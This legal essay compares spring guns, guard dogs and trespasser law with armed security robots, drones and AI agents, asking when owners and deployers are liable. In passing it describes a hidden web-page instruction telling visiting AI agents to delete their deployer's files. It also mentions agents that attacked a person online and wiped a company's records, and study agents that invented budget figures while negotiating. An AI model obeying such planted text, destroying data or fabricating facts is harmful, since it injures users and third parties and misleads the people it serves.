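A guard dog has some judgement and can bark and recognise its owner, but English law still generally requires a person to be there who can call it off. In *Cummings v Granger* (1977), an Alsatian loose at night in a London scrapyard bit a woman who had come in without permission. The Court of Appeal held that the owner was not liable, partly because keeping a dog there for protection was reasonable. But by then Parliament had passed the Guard Dogs Act 1975, which requires a handler to be on the premises and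 in control of the dog unless the dog is secured. The Act does not apply to homes or farmland.

Knightscope, a Californian company, makes robots that patrol shopping malls. *Unauthorized Use of Force and Robotic Security Guards*, a post from about 2017 by a law student named Bigda, describes robots that move without human help but can only observe, report and speak. Bigda expected customers to want robots that could detain people, but wrote that existing law still required a human to authorise any force. Even an unarmed robot can hurt someone. A 300-pound Knightscope robot knocked over a toddler at a Californian mall, causing cuts and bruises. Bigda blamed a malfunction, and Knightscope temporarily withdrew the robots.

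Bigda did not discuss spring guns, but two years later Meyerowitz applied *Katko* to security robots. On *Katko*'s reasoning, a mall would be liable, as the Brineys were, if its robot shot a shoplifter. It would not be liable if the robot followed the shoplifter to the exit and called the police, because an employee could lawfully do the same.

### A person who can be questioned

Even if a turret had all four abilities to the standard of a trained guard, its opponents could still argue that deadly force needs a person who believes it necessary. *Model Penal Code section 3.04* justifies force in self-defence when "the actor believes that such force is immediately necessary" against unlawful force "on the present occasion". The Code's rule on defending other people also depends on belief. A householder asleep upstairs has no belief about a man in the hall, and it is doubtful at best that a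 threat score of 0.97 from the turret's software counts as one.

If the householder says he formed the belief in advance, because he was sure that anyone who broke in with a drawn gun would have to be shot, he is describing a belief about a kind of intruder, not about this man on this occasion. Ceballos could have said much the same about desperate thieves.

The second half of the argument is that a person who shoots someone can be held to account afterwards. Police and jurors can ask what they saw and why they did not shout or step back, and a court can send them to prison if their answers don't justify the shooting. Knowing this gives people a reason to hesitate before they fire. Nobody can punish a turret, and its owner can explain why he bought it and how he set it up, but not why it fired at a particular person.

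The turret could store video, sensor readings and the scores behind each decision, and this record may be more reliable than a terrified householder's memory. Reason (2020), a libertarian magazine, anticipated a similar argument for police robots, which would not shoot out of fear for their own lives as a human officer might. The magazine replied that programming can be bad. A bad program may also run on thousands of machines and so affect many more encounters than one officer's panic.

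A robot also lacks one justification for deadly force that a human guard has, because it has no life to lose. A guard may kill to save himself, but if a burglar attacks a robot with a crowbar, only property is at stake. The robot therefore may not use deadly force to protect itself, and it can wait for better evidence when a guard could not. A court that asks what a human guard could have done must leave out the danger to that guard, because no guard was there, just as it should not imagine Edward Briney standing in his empty bedroom.

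A legislature could rewrite the rule about belief, and section 85 of the Restatement already excuses some devices in tort without requiring a belief. It would be harder to replace a person who hesitates because they will have to answer for the shot. The turret is easiest to justify when an armed killer has entered a house where an infirm person is asleep and there is no time to wake anyone. A reliable machine might save that person's life, and a ban would prevent that. But the machine would also be active every other night, when the person at the door is far more likely to be a neighbour or a paramedic.

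*The Right to Bear (Robotic) Arms* (Terzian, 2013) argues that the US constitutional right to bear arms includes a right to employ a bodyguard, human or robot. Even if it does, that right does not settle when the bodyguard may shoot.

### Armed robots and drones in private hands

A person controls the use of force by the armed drones now entering American schools. CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* describes Mithril Defense drones that pilots in Austin, Texas, guide down school corridors at up to 50 miles per hour. The first schools to use them are in Colorado, Florida and Georgia. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Some schools installing pepper-spraying drones to help stop active school shooters* (2026) put the number of schools at at least nine. Roebuck's *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (2026), a report on a Florida high school, says the company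 aims to reach an attacker within 15 seconds.

These drones are supervised, even if the pilot is far away in Austin, because the pilot is watching and can stop them. The pilot can also testify afterwards. This supervision does not make the drones safe. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected in June 2026 that the company's demonstrations involved crashing drones into stationary mannequins, and that a gunman shooting at a drone could hit people fleeing behind it.

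The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, also separates remote control from autonomy. After police in Dallas used a remote-controlled robot to kill a gunman in 2016, it accepted that lethal remote force can be constitutional, but said the country was "far from ready to contemplate" force by fully autonomous police robots.

Few American laws cover armed robots owned by private citizens. A 2018 federal law bans flying a drone with a dangerous weapon attached unless the Federal Aviation Administration permits it, and violators can be fined up to $25,000. The ban does not cover robots on the ground.

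State legislators have also tried to ban armed ground robots. The California Legislature's *SB 93* (2025) would have banned people from operating a robotic device fitted with a weapon, but it failed on 2 February 2026. Legilist's *SB 93* lists a proposed fine of $100 to $2,000 and an exemption for government officials doing their jobs. An earlier California bill had no exemption for the police, and the governor vetoed it, according to DroneXL's *California governor vetoes ban on armed police drones* (2024). In Arkansas, a bill against making, selling or operating armed robots and drones failed in the House on 7 April 2025, according to Plural Policy's *HB 1504* (2025). Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* mentions a Montana proposal that would have covered everyone, including local police.

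New York's bill was in committee in January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY S03133* (2025). The New York State Senate's text counts stun guns and chemical irritants as weapons, so it would cover a robot with pepper spray. But it defines a robotic device as one capable of "locomotion, navigation, or movement on the ground", so it may not cover a turret bolted to a wall, the closest modern equivalent of a spring gun.

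Guariglia (2026) wrote on 30 November, in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, that no laws protect Americans from armed police drones and robots. For private owners, the ordinary law of assault and homicide still applies once a machine has hurt someone, but a specific ban would let the authorities act before anyone is hurt.

### When people may use force against a robot

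People who meet a security robot have to judge what it might do to them, and their fear can be reasonable in law even if it is mistaken. *Self-Defense Against Robots and Drones* (Froomkin and Colangelo, 2015) examines when American law lets people use force against robots. It treats the right to defend oneself against a physical attack as obvious in most cases, and concentrates on robots that trespass, spy or merely seem threatening.

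The robot's value matters too. In GE's interview *Robot Law*, Froomkin explained that a person may damage a drone only if the harm they fear is worth roughly as much as the drone, so destroying an expensive-looking drone is harder to justify. A Californian small-claims judge found that a man acted unreasonably when he had his son shoot down a neighbour's drone, whether or not it was over the man's land.

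A conference version of *Self-Defense Against Robots* identified seven problems in the law, all involving uncertainty, usually about what a robot can or will do. It proposed banning the arming of robots or requiring robots to give clearer notice of their capabilities. Both would help with security robots. A trespasser who sees a robot raise an arm may smash the robot in reasonable fear. If its software classifies the blow as an attack and responds with more force, the two mistakes can lead to a serious injury. The robot should back away, since its owner risks losing only a machine.

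### Software that strikes back

Software that defends a network can refuse a connection, lock a stolen account or cut off an infected computer. All of this happens inside the owner's systems, where an employee could do the same, so the present-owner rule doesn't prohibit it. The software may lock out customers by mistake, but the owner can usually let them back in.

A file that reports its location after a thief opens it is harder to classify, because it makes something happen on a computer the owner does not control. Breaking into the attacker's machine to wipe or disable it is easier to classify. Like the engineering firm's break-in, it would generally be a crime, even when a victim does it, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in the United States or the Computer Misuse Act 1990 in Britain.

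The law on physical force gives the victim little support for striking back at the attacker's machine. Force in defence of property must be necessary to stop the intrusion. A householder may push a burglar out of the door, but may not follow him home and smash his furniture. Blocking the connection usually stops a network intrusion, so anything the victim does to the attacker's machine after that is closer to punishment than defence.

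Identifying an attacker is also much harder online than at a front door. A network address shows which machine sent the traffic but not who was controlling it, and the machine may belong to another victim, like the hospital in the case of the stolen design files. The machine may also be in a country with its own computer-crime laws, whose government could mistake a company's counter-attack for one by a foreign state. And whoever sends a destructive program can't always stop it once it has started to spread.

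Some members of Congress tried to relax the ban with the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, introduced in 2017 and again in 2019. The bill would have given victims a defence to prosecution for some intrusions, such as those meant to identify an attacker, but would not have let them destroy other people's data. Neither version passed.

Better judgement in a machine therefore helps a network's defender less than it helps the owner of a turret. A householder may sometimes shoot an intruder, and a turret might share that permission. A company has no such permission to damage an attacker's computer. Even if an AI agent found the right machine, harmed no one else's and stopped at the right moment, its deployer would have no better defence than an employee who did the same thing by hand.

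## What is owed to trespassers, and whether a warning changes it

Bird, Katko and the boys at Ceballos's garage were all trespassers. For most of the past two centuries, English and American occupiers owed trespassers very little, and an owner who left a deadly danger on his land often paid nothing when it killed a trespasser. Spring guns were an exception, though for a few years in England the owner of one could escape liability if the victim knew about it.

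### Why a pit was lawful and a trap was not

Nineteenth-century judges started from the owner's freedom to use his land as he chose, provided he did not interfere with other people's rights. Bailey (2012), in *Occupiers' Liability*, a history of the English law, explains that they refused to make owners take steps to protect trespassers and were reluctant to make anyone liable for failing to help. One judge, Willes, wrote in 1867 that nobody could sue even "a spiteful man" who saw another person running into danger and did not warn him. In 1860 a man who fell into an excavation on waste land between two highways recovered no damages. He might have won if the hole had been right beside the road, where it would have endangered lawful travellers.

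A trap differed from a pit in its purpose. In *Deane v Clayton* (1817), a dog chased a hare into the defendant's wood and died on iron spikes he had fixed there to stop dogs. One judge, Dallas, thought an owner could dig a ditch as wide as he liked on his own land and would not be liable if a trespassing person or animal fell in. Another judge, Park, pointed out that in the old case supporting this view, in which a mare fell into a pit, nobody had found that the owner dug the pit to kill mares. The court divided evenly, so the case settled nothing, but later judges also looked at purpose. In *Bird v Holbrook*, the lack of a notice counted against Holbrook because it suggested that he wanted to injure thieves rather than deter them.

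The U.S. Supreme Court's *United Zinc & Chemical Co. v. Britt* (1922) shows how little an owner had to do about a danger that merely existed. The company had demolished a chemical works on the edge of Iola, Kansas, leaving an open cellar that filled with water. It knew that the water, which looked clear, contained sulphuric acid and zinc sulphate, but the land had no fence or warning sign. In 1916 two brothers, aged eight and eleven, got into the water and died.

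The parents lost. Justice Holmes wrote for the majority that an owner may assume adults will obey the law and stay out, and so owes them no duty to remove even a hidden danger. Spring guns were different because their owner expected a trespasser. Children had no greater rights unless the owner had in effect invited them, for example by exposing something certain to attract them. Nobody had shown that the boys could see the pool before they trespassed, or that other children often went there. Three justices dissented and would have let a jury decide whether the company should have expected children on unfenced land beside a town of about 10,000 people.

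### From recklessness to reasonable care

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, was just as strict in *Addie v Dumbreck* (1929). A Scottish colliery hauled waste across a field with a cable that ran round a large wheel. The company knew that children played in the field, and its staff sometimes told them to leave. Employees started the machinery without taking precautions, and the wheel crushed a four-year-old boy. The Lords held that he was a trespasser, and that an occupier was liable to a trespasser only for an act done with "the deliberate intention of doing harm" or with reckless disregard of his presence.

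A spring gun failed that test, but an ordinary dangerous machine usually passed it. Bailey criticises the judges for hardly considering whether the company was reckless, even though the company knew that children came and had no system to prevent an accident. Other judges softened the rule by pretending that an occupier who tolerated trespassers had given them permission to be there.

The California Supreme Court abandoned the old categories in *Rowland v. Christian* (1968). James Rowland was a guest in Nancy Christian's apartment when a cracked tap handle broke in his hand and severed tendons and a nerve. She had known about the crack for weeks and had not warned him. The court held that an occupier must act as a reasonable person would, given the probability of injury to others. Whether the victim was a trespasser, a guest or a customer may affect what is reasonable, but does not decide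 the case.

Rowland was not a trespasser, so the judges went well beyond what his claim required. Rabinovitz and Rabin write in *A Tort Story* that the parties, their lawyers and the lower courts had not considered such a radical solution. Two judges dissented, arguing that a grocery plainly owes more to a customer than to someone trying to get in after closing time.

Britain changed its law more cautiously, in the House of Lords' *British Railways Board v. Herrington* (1972). In 1965 a six-year-old boy had got past a broken fence and touched a live rail. Railway staff had known for weeks that children had been on the line. The judges found the railway liable and abandoned the rule in *Addie*, but they did not give trespassers the full protection of negligence law. Lord Reid reasoned that trespassers force a relationship on the occupier. The occupier therefore had to do only what a conscientious,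 humane person with the same knowledge, skill and resources would have done, so a poor occupier might escape liability where a large organisation would not.

The other four judges described the duty in different words. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, thought the result unsatisfactory and proposed a statute. Lord Pearson, one of the five judges, worried that a general duty of care would let turkey thieves sue farmers, so the drafters treated whether an occupier owes a duty and what the duty requires as separate questions.

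Under the *Occupiers' Liability Act 1984*, which still applies in England and Wales, an occupier owes a trespasser a duty only if three conditions are met:

- The occupier knows of the danger or has reasonable grounds to believe it exists.
- The occupier knows, or has reasonable grounds to believe, that the trespasser is near the danger or may come near it.
- The risk is one against which the occupier may reasonably be expected to offer some protection.

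The occupier must then take reasonable care to see that the trespasser is not injured on the premises. A reasonable warning can be enough to meet this duty, and the occupier owes no duty over risks that the trespasser willingly accepted. Trespassers cannot claim under the Act for damaged property. Unlike Lord Reid, the officials who prepared the Act assumed that courts would ignore the particular occupier's finances. Trespassers have gained little from the Act in practice. Bailey found only one claimant in the reported cases who seemed to have won under it.

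### The trespasser who knew about the guns

In *Ilott v Wilkes* (1820) a man went into a wood to gather nuts. He knew the owner had set spring guns there but not where they were, and one shot him when he stepped on a hidden wire. The Court of King's Bench rejected his claim, applying the maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, which means someone who accepts a risk cannot sue if it harms him. Justice Holroyd added that because the man knew about the guns, firing one was his own act and not the owner's.

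The judges accepted that a warning alone does not entitle an owner to shoot a trespasser he sees. They ruled for the owner because they thought the victim had given up his claim.

Bohlen and Burns thought it was a mistake to treat knowing about a danger as agreeing to be hurt. If an owner stands at his gate with a gun and threatens to shoot, a man who walks on is hoping that the owner will relent. The man in the wood was hoping to miss the wires that set off the gun, and his chances were no worse. Neither man has agreed to be shot. They also pointed out that a victim's carelessness, or even a deliberate choice to face a known danger, has never excused someone who injures him intentionally. A notice does keep some people out, and it is evidence that the owner meant to deter them, but it does not mean that those who enter anyway have consented to the injury.

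American courts never accepted *Ilott* in full. The Connecticut judges who rejected it in 1840 thought it came from the same spirit as England's game laws and had no place in America. According to Bohlen and Burns, no American court had gone further by 1926 than suggesting that a trespasser could not recover damages if he knew about a gun set at a proper time to stop burglars.

The Restatement of Torts has a stricter rule, which the Supreme Court of Iowa quoted in Katko's case. An owner cannot "gain a privilege" to protect mere property with a deadly device by giving notice of it. This follows from the present-owner rule, because an owner who may not shoot a thief in person may not do so after a warning either. A warning matters only when the owner already has a right to use force but must first ask the intruder to leave. A sign about the shotgun might have kept Katko out of the farmhouse,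 but it would not have given the Brineys a right to shoot him if he had gone in.

### What Parliament banned, and what it left alone

*Ilott* provoked strong protest, and seven years later Parliament passed the Spring Guns Act 1827. The Act banned spring guns, man traps and any other "engine" set to kill or gravely injure people. Section 31 of the Offences against the Person Act 1861 replaced it and, as originally enacted, allowed a sentence of three years' penal servitude.

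Section 31 exempts vermin traps and devices that protect a house at night. The exception for houses means only that setting such a device is not an offence under section 31. The householder still has no right to shoot whoever comes in, and the victim could sue.

The 1827 Act banned only devices that could kill or seriously injure someone. In 1857 a man lost a claim under the Act because he had not shown that the device that hurt him was that dangerous. He had touched a wire that set off a loud explosion, which knocked him down and slightly hurt his face and eyes.

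Prosecutions are rare, but the Court of Appeal upheld a conviction in *Cockburn, R v* (2008). Nigel Cockburn had welded about twenty four-inch nails to heavy steel plates, hung the object from the roof of a shed and wired it to the door. In July 2006 an army officer lawfully investigating the property pushed the door open, and the nails struck the arm he had raised to protect his face. Cockburn argued that the object was not an engine because only gravity moved it. The judges disagreed and said that even a deep pit with lethal spikes hidden at the bottom would count as a man trap. Digging a pit is lawful in itself, but not if the owner turns it into a device for killing people.

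In an earlier case, *R v Munks* (1964), the judges read section 31 more narrowly. A man had run electric wires to a French window to keep his wife out of the house. He escaped conviction because the judges thought an engine had to be a mechanical contrivance, which the wires were not. A motorised gun turret would clearly be an engine, but software on its own probably would not, and it seldom threatens life directly.

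The Court of Appeal contrasted these devices with defensive measures such as broken glass on walls and spiked fences. A spike injures only someone who touches it, and by day he can usually see it first. Bohlen and Burns argued that custom serves as a warning at night, because a trespasser knows that walls often have glass on top even if he can't see the glass on this one. An owner who uses something unusual has to take reasonable steps to warn likely trespassers about it. Here a warning does help the owner, because the injury is minor and the device works mainly by deterring people.

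Even an ordinary fence has to be properly built. American courts made fence owners pay for cattle that got tangled in loosely strung barbed wire. But in 1890 a Pennsylvania pedestrian who slipped on an icy pavement and impaled his hand on a spiked railing lost his case, because the railing was lawful and the spikes kept boys from climbing over it.

### Machines and software that stay on the owner's property

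These rules fit an AI system that stays on its owner's premises. Suppose an AI-controlled forklift works overnight in an unstaffed warehouse and hits a child who has climbed in through a broken fence. The forklift is a danger, not a trap, because its owner did not mean it to hurt anyone. Under *Addie* the owner would probably have won unless he knew the child was there. Under the 1984 Act the family could win if the owner had reason to expect children and could reasonably have mended the fence or made the forklift stop when it detected a person. In California a jury would ask whether the owner had acted reasonably overall.

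A warning sign might satisfy the owner's duty to an adult burglar, but not to a child too young to read it. If the owner had programmed the forklift to ram intruders, it would be a kind of spring gun, and no sign would excuse him from liability.

A login page or a blocked connection is more like an ordinary fence, since the outsider loses only access. A website's owner could also set a trap by hiding an instruction on a page for any visiting AI agent to delete its deployer's files. Like a spring gun, the trap would act on whoever came along, whether the agent was sent to steal data or was reading the page aloud to a blind person.

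A website trap that destroys a deployer's files would damage property but injure nobody, so the rule against maiming trespassers does not settle whether it is lawful. The nearest old case is *Deane v Clayton*, in which the judges disagreed over a trap's harm to a dog. Bohlen and Burns cite an 1841 English case as authority that the 1827 Act did not cover devices meant only for animals. Modern computer-crime law may be a bigger obstacle for the website's owner, because deliberately causing the deletion of someone else's data without permission is generally an offence. A notice saying "AI agents enter at their own risk" would be weak evidence that a deployer had agreed to lose its files, especially if no person saw it.

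### When the agent is the one that enters

The roles of landowner and trespasser are reversed when an AI agent goes out and harms someone. Neither Shambaugh, the volunteer whom an agent attacked online, nor the car rental firms that lost their records in the PocketOS deletion had entered the deployer's property. When an agent breaks into a company's server, the agent is the intruder and the company is in the landowner's position.

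The reasons for owing trespassers little do not protect a deployer whose agent enters someone else's server. Judges hesitated to make occupiers liable for failing to help, but a deployer acts when it sends an agent out. Holmes thought a landowner could assume that other people would obey the law and stay out, and here the server's owner can assume the same of the deployer. An occupier could also complain that the trespasser had forced a relationship on it, but the deployer cannot say that of the victim.

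Lord Reid drew a better comparison in the House of Lords when he contrasted the occupier with a driver, who chooses to enter a relationship with the public. The driver must meet the standard of a reasonable person with adequate skill, knowledge and resources, and should not drive if he cannot. A deployer who releases an agent onto the internet has made a similar choice. On this reasoning, a court should not lower the standard for a hobbyist with little money and no idea how the agent works.

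People who connect a computer to the internet do not consent to automated programs probing it merely because they know it will happen. A deployer who argues that they do repeats the mistake in *Ilott* of treating knowledge of a risk as consent to it. A shopkeeper knows that there are thieves about but has not agreed to be robbed. A company that left a database open without a password may still have its damages reduced in a negligence claim because it was partly at fault.

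Victims who never trespassed must still prove a tort, but the deployer cannot rely against them on the low duty that occupiers owe to trespassers.

A server's owner may even use that rule against the deployer. Suppose the deployer's agent enters the server without permission, copies a corrupted file that the owner had merely left there, and so damages the deployer's own systems. The old judges would have had little sympathy for a trespasser who complained about what he found. The 1984 Act would not help the deployer either, because it does not cover damage to property or injuries away from the premises.

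### What terms, notices and disclaimers can do

A user who accepts a provider's terms of service makes a contract that may limit what the user can claim, but British law restricts such terms. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 and the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business cannot use a contract or notice to avoid liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. For other losses caused by negligence, the term must be reasonable, or fair if the customer is a consumer. Both Acts also provide that agreeing to such a term, or knowing about it, does not by itself show that a person accepted the risk, whereas the judges in *Ilott* had treated knowledge of the risk as acceptance of it.

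American courts are generally more willing to enforce these terms, particularly against businesses and against users who had to click to accept them. They are much less willing to let a company escape liability for harm it caused intentionally or recklessly. A user may also have agreed to less than the provider hopes. A user who accepts that a coding agent "may make mistakes" has probably accepted the risk of faulty code, but may not have accepted the risk of losing every backup.

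A contract normally binds only the people who made it. Terms between PocketOS and the rental firms could limit the firms' claims against PocketOS. Terms between PocketOS and Cursor would not ordinarily bind the rental firms, let alone the drivers who came to collect their cars. Permission is limited in a similar way. In an English case from 1858, which Bailey describes, a builder left slates on a private road with the owner's consent, and someone using the road lawfully at night drove a horse and carriage into them. The builder was liable for the injured horse because the owner's consent gave him no right to endanger other people using the road.

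A notice on a deployer's website gives the deployer even less protection against claims by strangers. Occupiers could once use a notice to exclude liability to visitors because they could set the terms of entry. While drafting the 1984 Act, a government lawyer named Sutherland observed that this reasoning does not apply to a trespasser, who "is not supposed to be there at all", so a notice cannot set the terms of his entry. Bailey notes that some writers disagree, arguing that a trespasser who has seen such a notice could not reasonably expect protection. Neither view helps a deployer against someone like Shambaugh, who had not entered the deployer's property and may never have seen its website.

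Disclaimers protect deployers better when an agent provides information than when it takes actions. If an agent sends a stranger a market report and says that the figures may be wrong, the stranger can check or ignore them, and a court may find it unreasonable to have relied on them. A warning that an agent may delete files is useless to someone who learns of it after the files are gone. A deployer also cannot obtain consent by having its agent announce that it will test a company's security unless somebody objects. The company may never read the message, and silence does not normally count as permission.

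Notices can be more useful to the people agents visit. A public website ordinarily gives anyone permission to view its pages, but its owner can post a notice to try to withdraw that permission from AI agents. In the United States, ignoring such a notice is not automatically a computer crime, especially if the pages are open to everyone. But if an agent reads the notice and then gets around a login page, its deployer will struggle to argue that the agent had permission to enter.

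## Whether setting the device counts as intending the injury

Battery requires intention, but the defendant need not be present when the injury happens or have a particular victim in mind. Edward Briney lived several miles from the farmhouse where his shotgun hit Marvin Katko, and he had set it five weeks earlier for whoever might open the bedroom door. His act could still be battery, because the test is what he intended when he set the gun. Similarly, a man who posts a bomb to an office intends the explosion even if he is asleep when it happens and does not know who will open the parcel.

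Briney's plan was also conditional, because the gun would hurt nobody if nobody came, but a plan to shoot whoever opens a door is still a plan to shoot someone. It is harder to say whether he planned to shoot anyone or only to frighten them, and the judges in *Katko* disagreed about how to decide that.

### Purpose, knowledge and recklessness

American tort law recognises two forms of intent. A person acts with purpose if he wants to cause the harmful contact. He acts with knowledge if he knows that his act is substantially certain to cause it, whether or not he wants it to. The Restatement, in a passage that Ayres and Balkin quote, treats a person who acts with knowledge "as if he had in fact desired to produce the result".

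The Supreme Court of Washington applied the test of knowledge to a five-year-old in *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955). Brian Dailey moved a garden chair, and Ruth Garratt fell and broke her hip when she tried to sit where it had been. The trial judge found that the boy had not meant to hurt her or play a prank. The Supreme Court held that he had still committed battery if he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit there, and it sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether he knew. The judge found that he did, and Garratt won.

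Someone who realises that his act carries a grave risk of harm, but is not substantially certain that harm will follow, is at most reckless. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A negligent person may not have noticed the risk, though a reasonable person would have. English judges have sometimes accepted recklessness as enough for battery, so a claimant in England may have less to prove.

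Suppose four owners each wire a shotgun to a door. The first aims at the visitor's legs because he wants to wound him. The second wants only a loud bang but knows the shot will pass through the place where the visitor has to stand. Both intend the injury. The third aims at the floor and takes the chance that pellets will bounce up, which is reckless. The fourth carelessly loads a live shell, thinking it is a blank, which is negligent.

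The difference affects what the victim can collect. Intent or recklessness can bring punitive damages. But liability insurance commonly excludes injuries that the policyholder intended, so if the victim proves intent, the insurer may not pay.

### Holmes's comparison with a man who fires the gun

In *United Zinc Chemical Co v. Britt*, the case of the two boys who died in a poisoned pool, Justice Holmes wrote that the owner of a spring gun has "expected the trespasser and prepared" an injury, and that this is no more justified than holding the gun and firing it.

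The comparison refutes the argument that an absent owner did not shoot anyone. But a man holding a gun can also fire it to frighten, and Holmes did not say how to treat an owner who claims he set his gun for that purpose. He did not need to address this because the case was about a pool and he mentioned spring guns only in passing.

### Larson's dissent

Justice Larson, the only member of the Iowa Supreme Court to dissent in *Katko*, thought his colleagues had assumed that the Brineys meant to shoot an intruder. Katko had accused them of setting the gun wilfully to kill or badly injure a trespasser, not of setting it carelessly. Larson argued that Katko therefore had to prove both that they intended to shoot and that shooting was unreasonable force. The trial judge had explained the limits on force to the jury but had never clearly asked it to decide what the Brineys intended.

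Both Brineys testified that they only wanted to scare intruders. They said the shot would "hit the floor eventually" and that they had set the gun "low so it couldn't kill anybody". Edward added that he had not expected the shot to go through the door "quite that hard".

Larson accepted that a jury could have disbelieved the Brineys, but he could not tell whether this jury had found that they meant to hurt someone or had held them liable merely for setting the gun. One instruction prohibited spring guns set "for the purpose of harming trespassers", which suggested that purpose mattered, but the list of things Katko had to prove did not include purpose. Larson would have ordered a new trial.

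Larson also proposed a rule for future cases. The owner of a building full of valuables could set a device meant to repel intruders without seriously injuring them. If it injured someone anyway, the owner would be liable only for negligence, though in another passage Larson spoke of gross negligence, which is harder to prove. He accepted that an owner who set a device on open land should be liable whatever the intent, because a trespasser there does little damage and may be a child. He did not object to banning spring guns wherever no life was at risk, as long as the court said so clearly.

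### The loaded shell and the hidden gun

The majority did not answer Larson directly. They noted that the Brineys had not objected to the list of things Katko had to prove, and had mainly argued that the law let them use a spring gun against a burglar. On intention, the majority observed that Edward denied wanting to injure anyone but "gave no explanation of why he used a loaded shell" or why he aimed the gun to hit a person already in the house.

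The loaded shell is strong evidence that Briney intended to injure someone, because a blank would have made the noise without wounding anyone. He knew how powerful the gun was, and he wired it so that whoever set it off would be standing at the door it pointed towards. If he thought the door would absorb more of the shot, he may have expected a less serious injury, but a person who intends a small wound is still liable in battery for a large one. His argument that he aimed low also hurts his case, because he had little reason to worry about killing anybody unless the shot might hit somebody.

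Hiding the gun is weaker evidence that Briney intended to injure someone. He admitted that he kept it secret to preserve the element of surprise, which is consistent with either an ambush or a plan to startle people with a bang. Still, an owner who only wants to frighten people away has good reason to put up a notice, which can scare them off before they are in the line of fire.

A properly instructed jury would probably have found that Briney intended the injury, based on what he knew if not on his purpose. Larson was still right that the trial judge should have put the question to the jury. The jury found malice and reckless disregard when it awarded punitive damages, but its instructions allowed it to award them for recklessness alone.

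### What the court decided about punitive damages

Because the Brineys had not challenged the $10,000 punitive award at trial, *Katko* is not authority on whether someone injured while committing a crime may receive punitive damages. The majority did restate Iowa's general rule that a jury may, but need not, award such damages for malice or for wanton and reckless disregard of other people's rights, and held that the evidence supported such a finding against the Brineys. Courts in Ohio and Colorado had already allowed punitive damages in similar cases, one involving buried dynamite and the other a gun hidden in a petrol pump.

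Larson would have ruled out punitive damages. He reasoned that compensation covers the victim's loss, but punitive damages are a windfall, and a burglar who receives them profits from his own crime. He thought a large compensatory award would deter owners well enough. He also cited a 1964 decision in which the House of Lords confined punitive damages to a few situations, including one where the defendant has calculated that his profit from the wrong may exceed the compensation he will owe.

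Larson's main objection does not apply to victims who did nothing wrong, such as the car rental firms that lost their records in the PocketOS deletion. The English category for calculated profit could also cover a company that keeps a harmful AI agent running because the agent earns more than its victims can claim.

### Three deployers

Suppose three shopkeepers, Adams, Baker and Clark, each leave an AI-controlled robot outside overnight to stop people sleeping in the shop doorway. Each robot rams a sleeper and breaks his arm.

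Adams had told his robot to ram anyone who lay down. He is in the same position as the owner of a spring gun, because he expected someone to sleep there and arranged for that person to be injured. It makes no difference that the robot chose the moment and the angle, or that Adams did not know who would come.

Baker had told her robot only to keep the doorway clear. But she had read records showing that it sometimes rammed people who refused to move, and she left it running. She expected someone to come, as Holmes's owner did, but she did not want anyone to be injured. Whether she intended the injury depends on how certain it was. If the robot rammed nearly everyone who refused to move, and someone refused most nights, she knew that an injury was substantially certain. If it rammed one person in a hundred, she was probably reckless.

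Even a small risk becomes a near certainty if the robot runs for long enough. If each encounter independently carries a 1% chance of a ramming, the chance of at least one ramming in 400 encounters is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98%. The American Law Institute's third Restatement of Torts advises courts not to find intent from such calculations unless the likely victim is a particular person or belongs to a small group in one place. Without that limit, a railway would be held to intend every death at its level crossings. The people who sleep in Baker's doorway may be a small enough group, but the strangers whom a widely used coding agent might harm are not. The agent's developer can therefore be almost sure that it will harm somebody and still not intend that harm in law.

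Clark gave the same instruction as Baker, but in months of testing his robot had always asked people to leave and then called him. He neither wanted the injury nor knew it would happen, so he did not intend it. He was not reckless either, because he was unaware of the danger. The reasoning about spring guns does not apply to him, because the owner of a spring gun chooses the injury, while Clark chose only a goal. His victim would have to prove negligence, as Larson would have required Katko to do if the Brineys had only meant to frighten him.

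Some deployers who claim to be surprised may have known more than they admit. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) told an agent in 50 trials to set up a server despite obstacles such as missing software and corrupted settings. The agent sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal, and it almost never just repeated a failed command. They also had pairs of agents negotiate a software licence 100 times, and the agents made up budget limits and costs that were not in their instructions.

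Gervais and Nay argue that, as such evidence accumulates, a deployer who puts an agent into a high-risk field without proper safeguards may be reckless. If the deployer deliberately avoids testing the agent, a court may infer that he knew of the danger. This argument is stronger for recklessness than for intent, because a deployer who knows that agents persist and bluff is still far from substantially certain that a robot will ram a sleeper. The experiments also had little human supervision. An AI coding agent designed and ran them and made the first assessment of the results.

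### Proposals for the deployer who did not intend the harm

In *Nature, Nurture, or Neither*, Shrestha proposes that courts in cases like Clark's first decide whether the harm came from the AI's own judgement rather than its design or a user's modification. If it did, the court would weigh whether the manufacturer or the user had more influence on that judgement. It could hold both liable or neither, so Clark's victim might still recover nothing.

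Ayres and Balkin worry that people could escape liability by using AI programs, because the programs have no intentions and many laws depend on intention. They would have the law presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They would require the people who design, maintain and use the program to take reasonable care where the law would hold a person liable only for acting recklessly, knowingly or on purpose.

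They defend this by arguing that the law often looks into a person's actual state of mind to protect freedom. An American public figure who sues for defamation, for example, must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, because a stricter rule might frighten people out of speaking. This reason does not apply to a program, which has no freedom to protect and cannot be frightened.

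Under this proposal Clark would be liable if the ramming was foreseeable and he had not taken reasonable care to prevent it. That is sensible, but it is the ordinary test for negligence. If courts took the presumed intention literally and attributed it to Clark, he would have committed battery by being careless, and his insurer might refuse to pay his victim. Gervais and Nay criticize Ayres and Balkin on other grounds, citing them as an example of denying that AI can have intentions and so underestimating how often the law constructs intent from conduct. This is unfair, since Ayres and Balkin propose ascribing intentions to programs.

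Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, look for evidence of human fault in how the AI system was built and behaved. They use the system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict outcomes as a proxy for foresight, and its safeguards as a proxy for care. Rewarding a system in training for getting around copyright protection is direct evidence that the developer intended to infringe. An instruction to maximise user engagement at all costs might show only recklessness or negligence.

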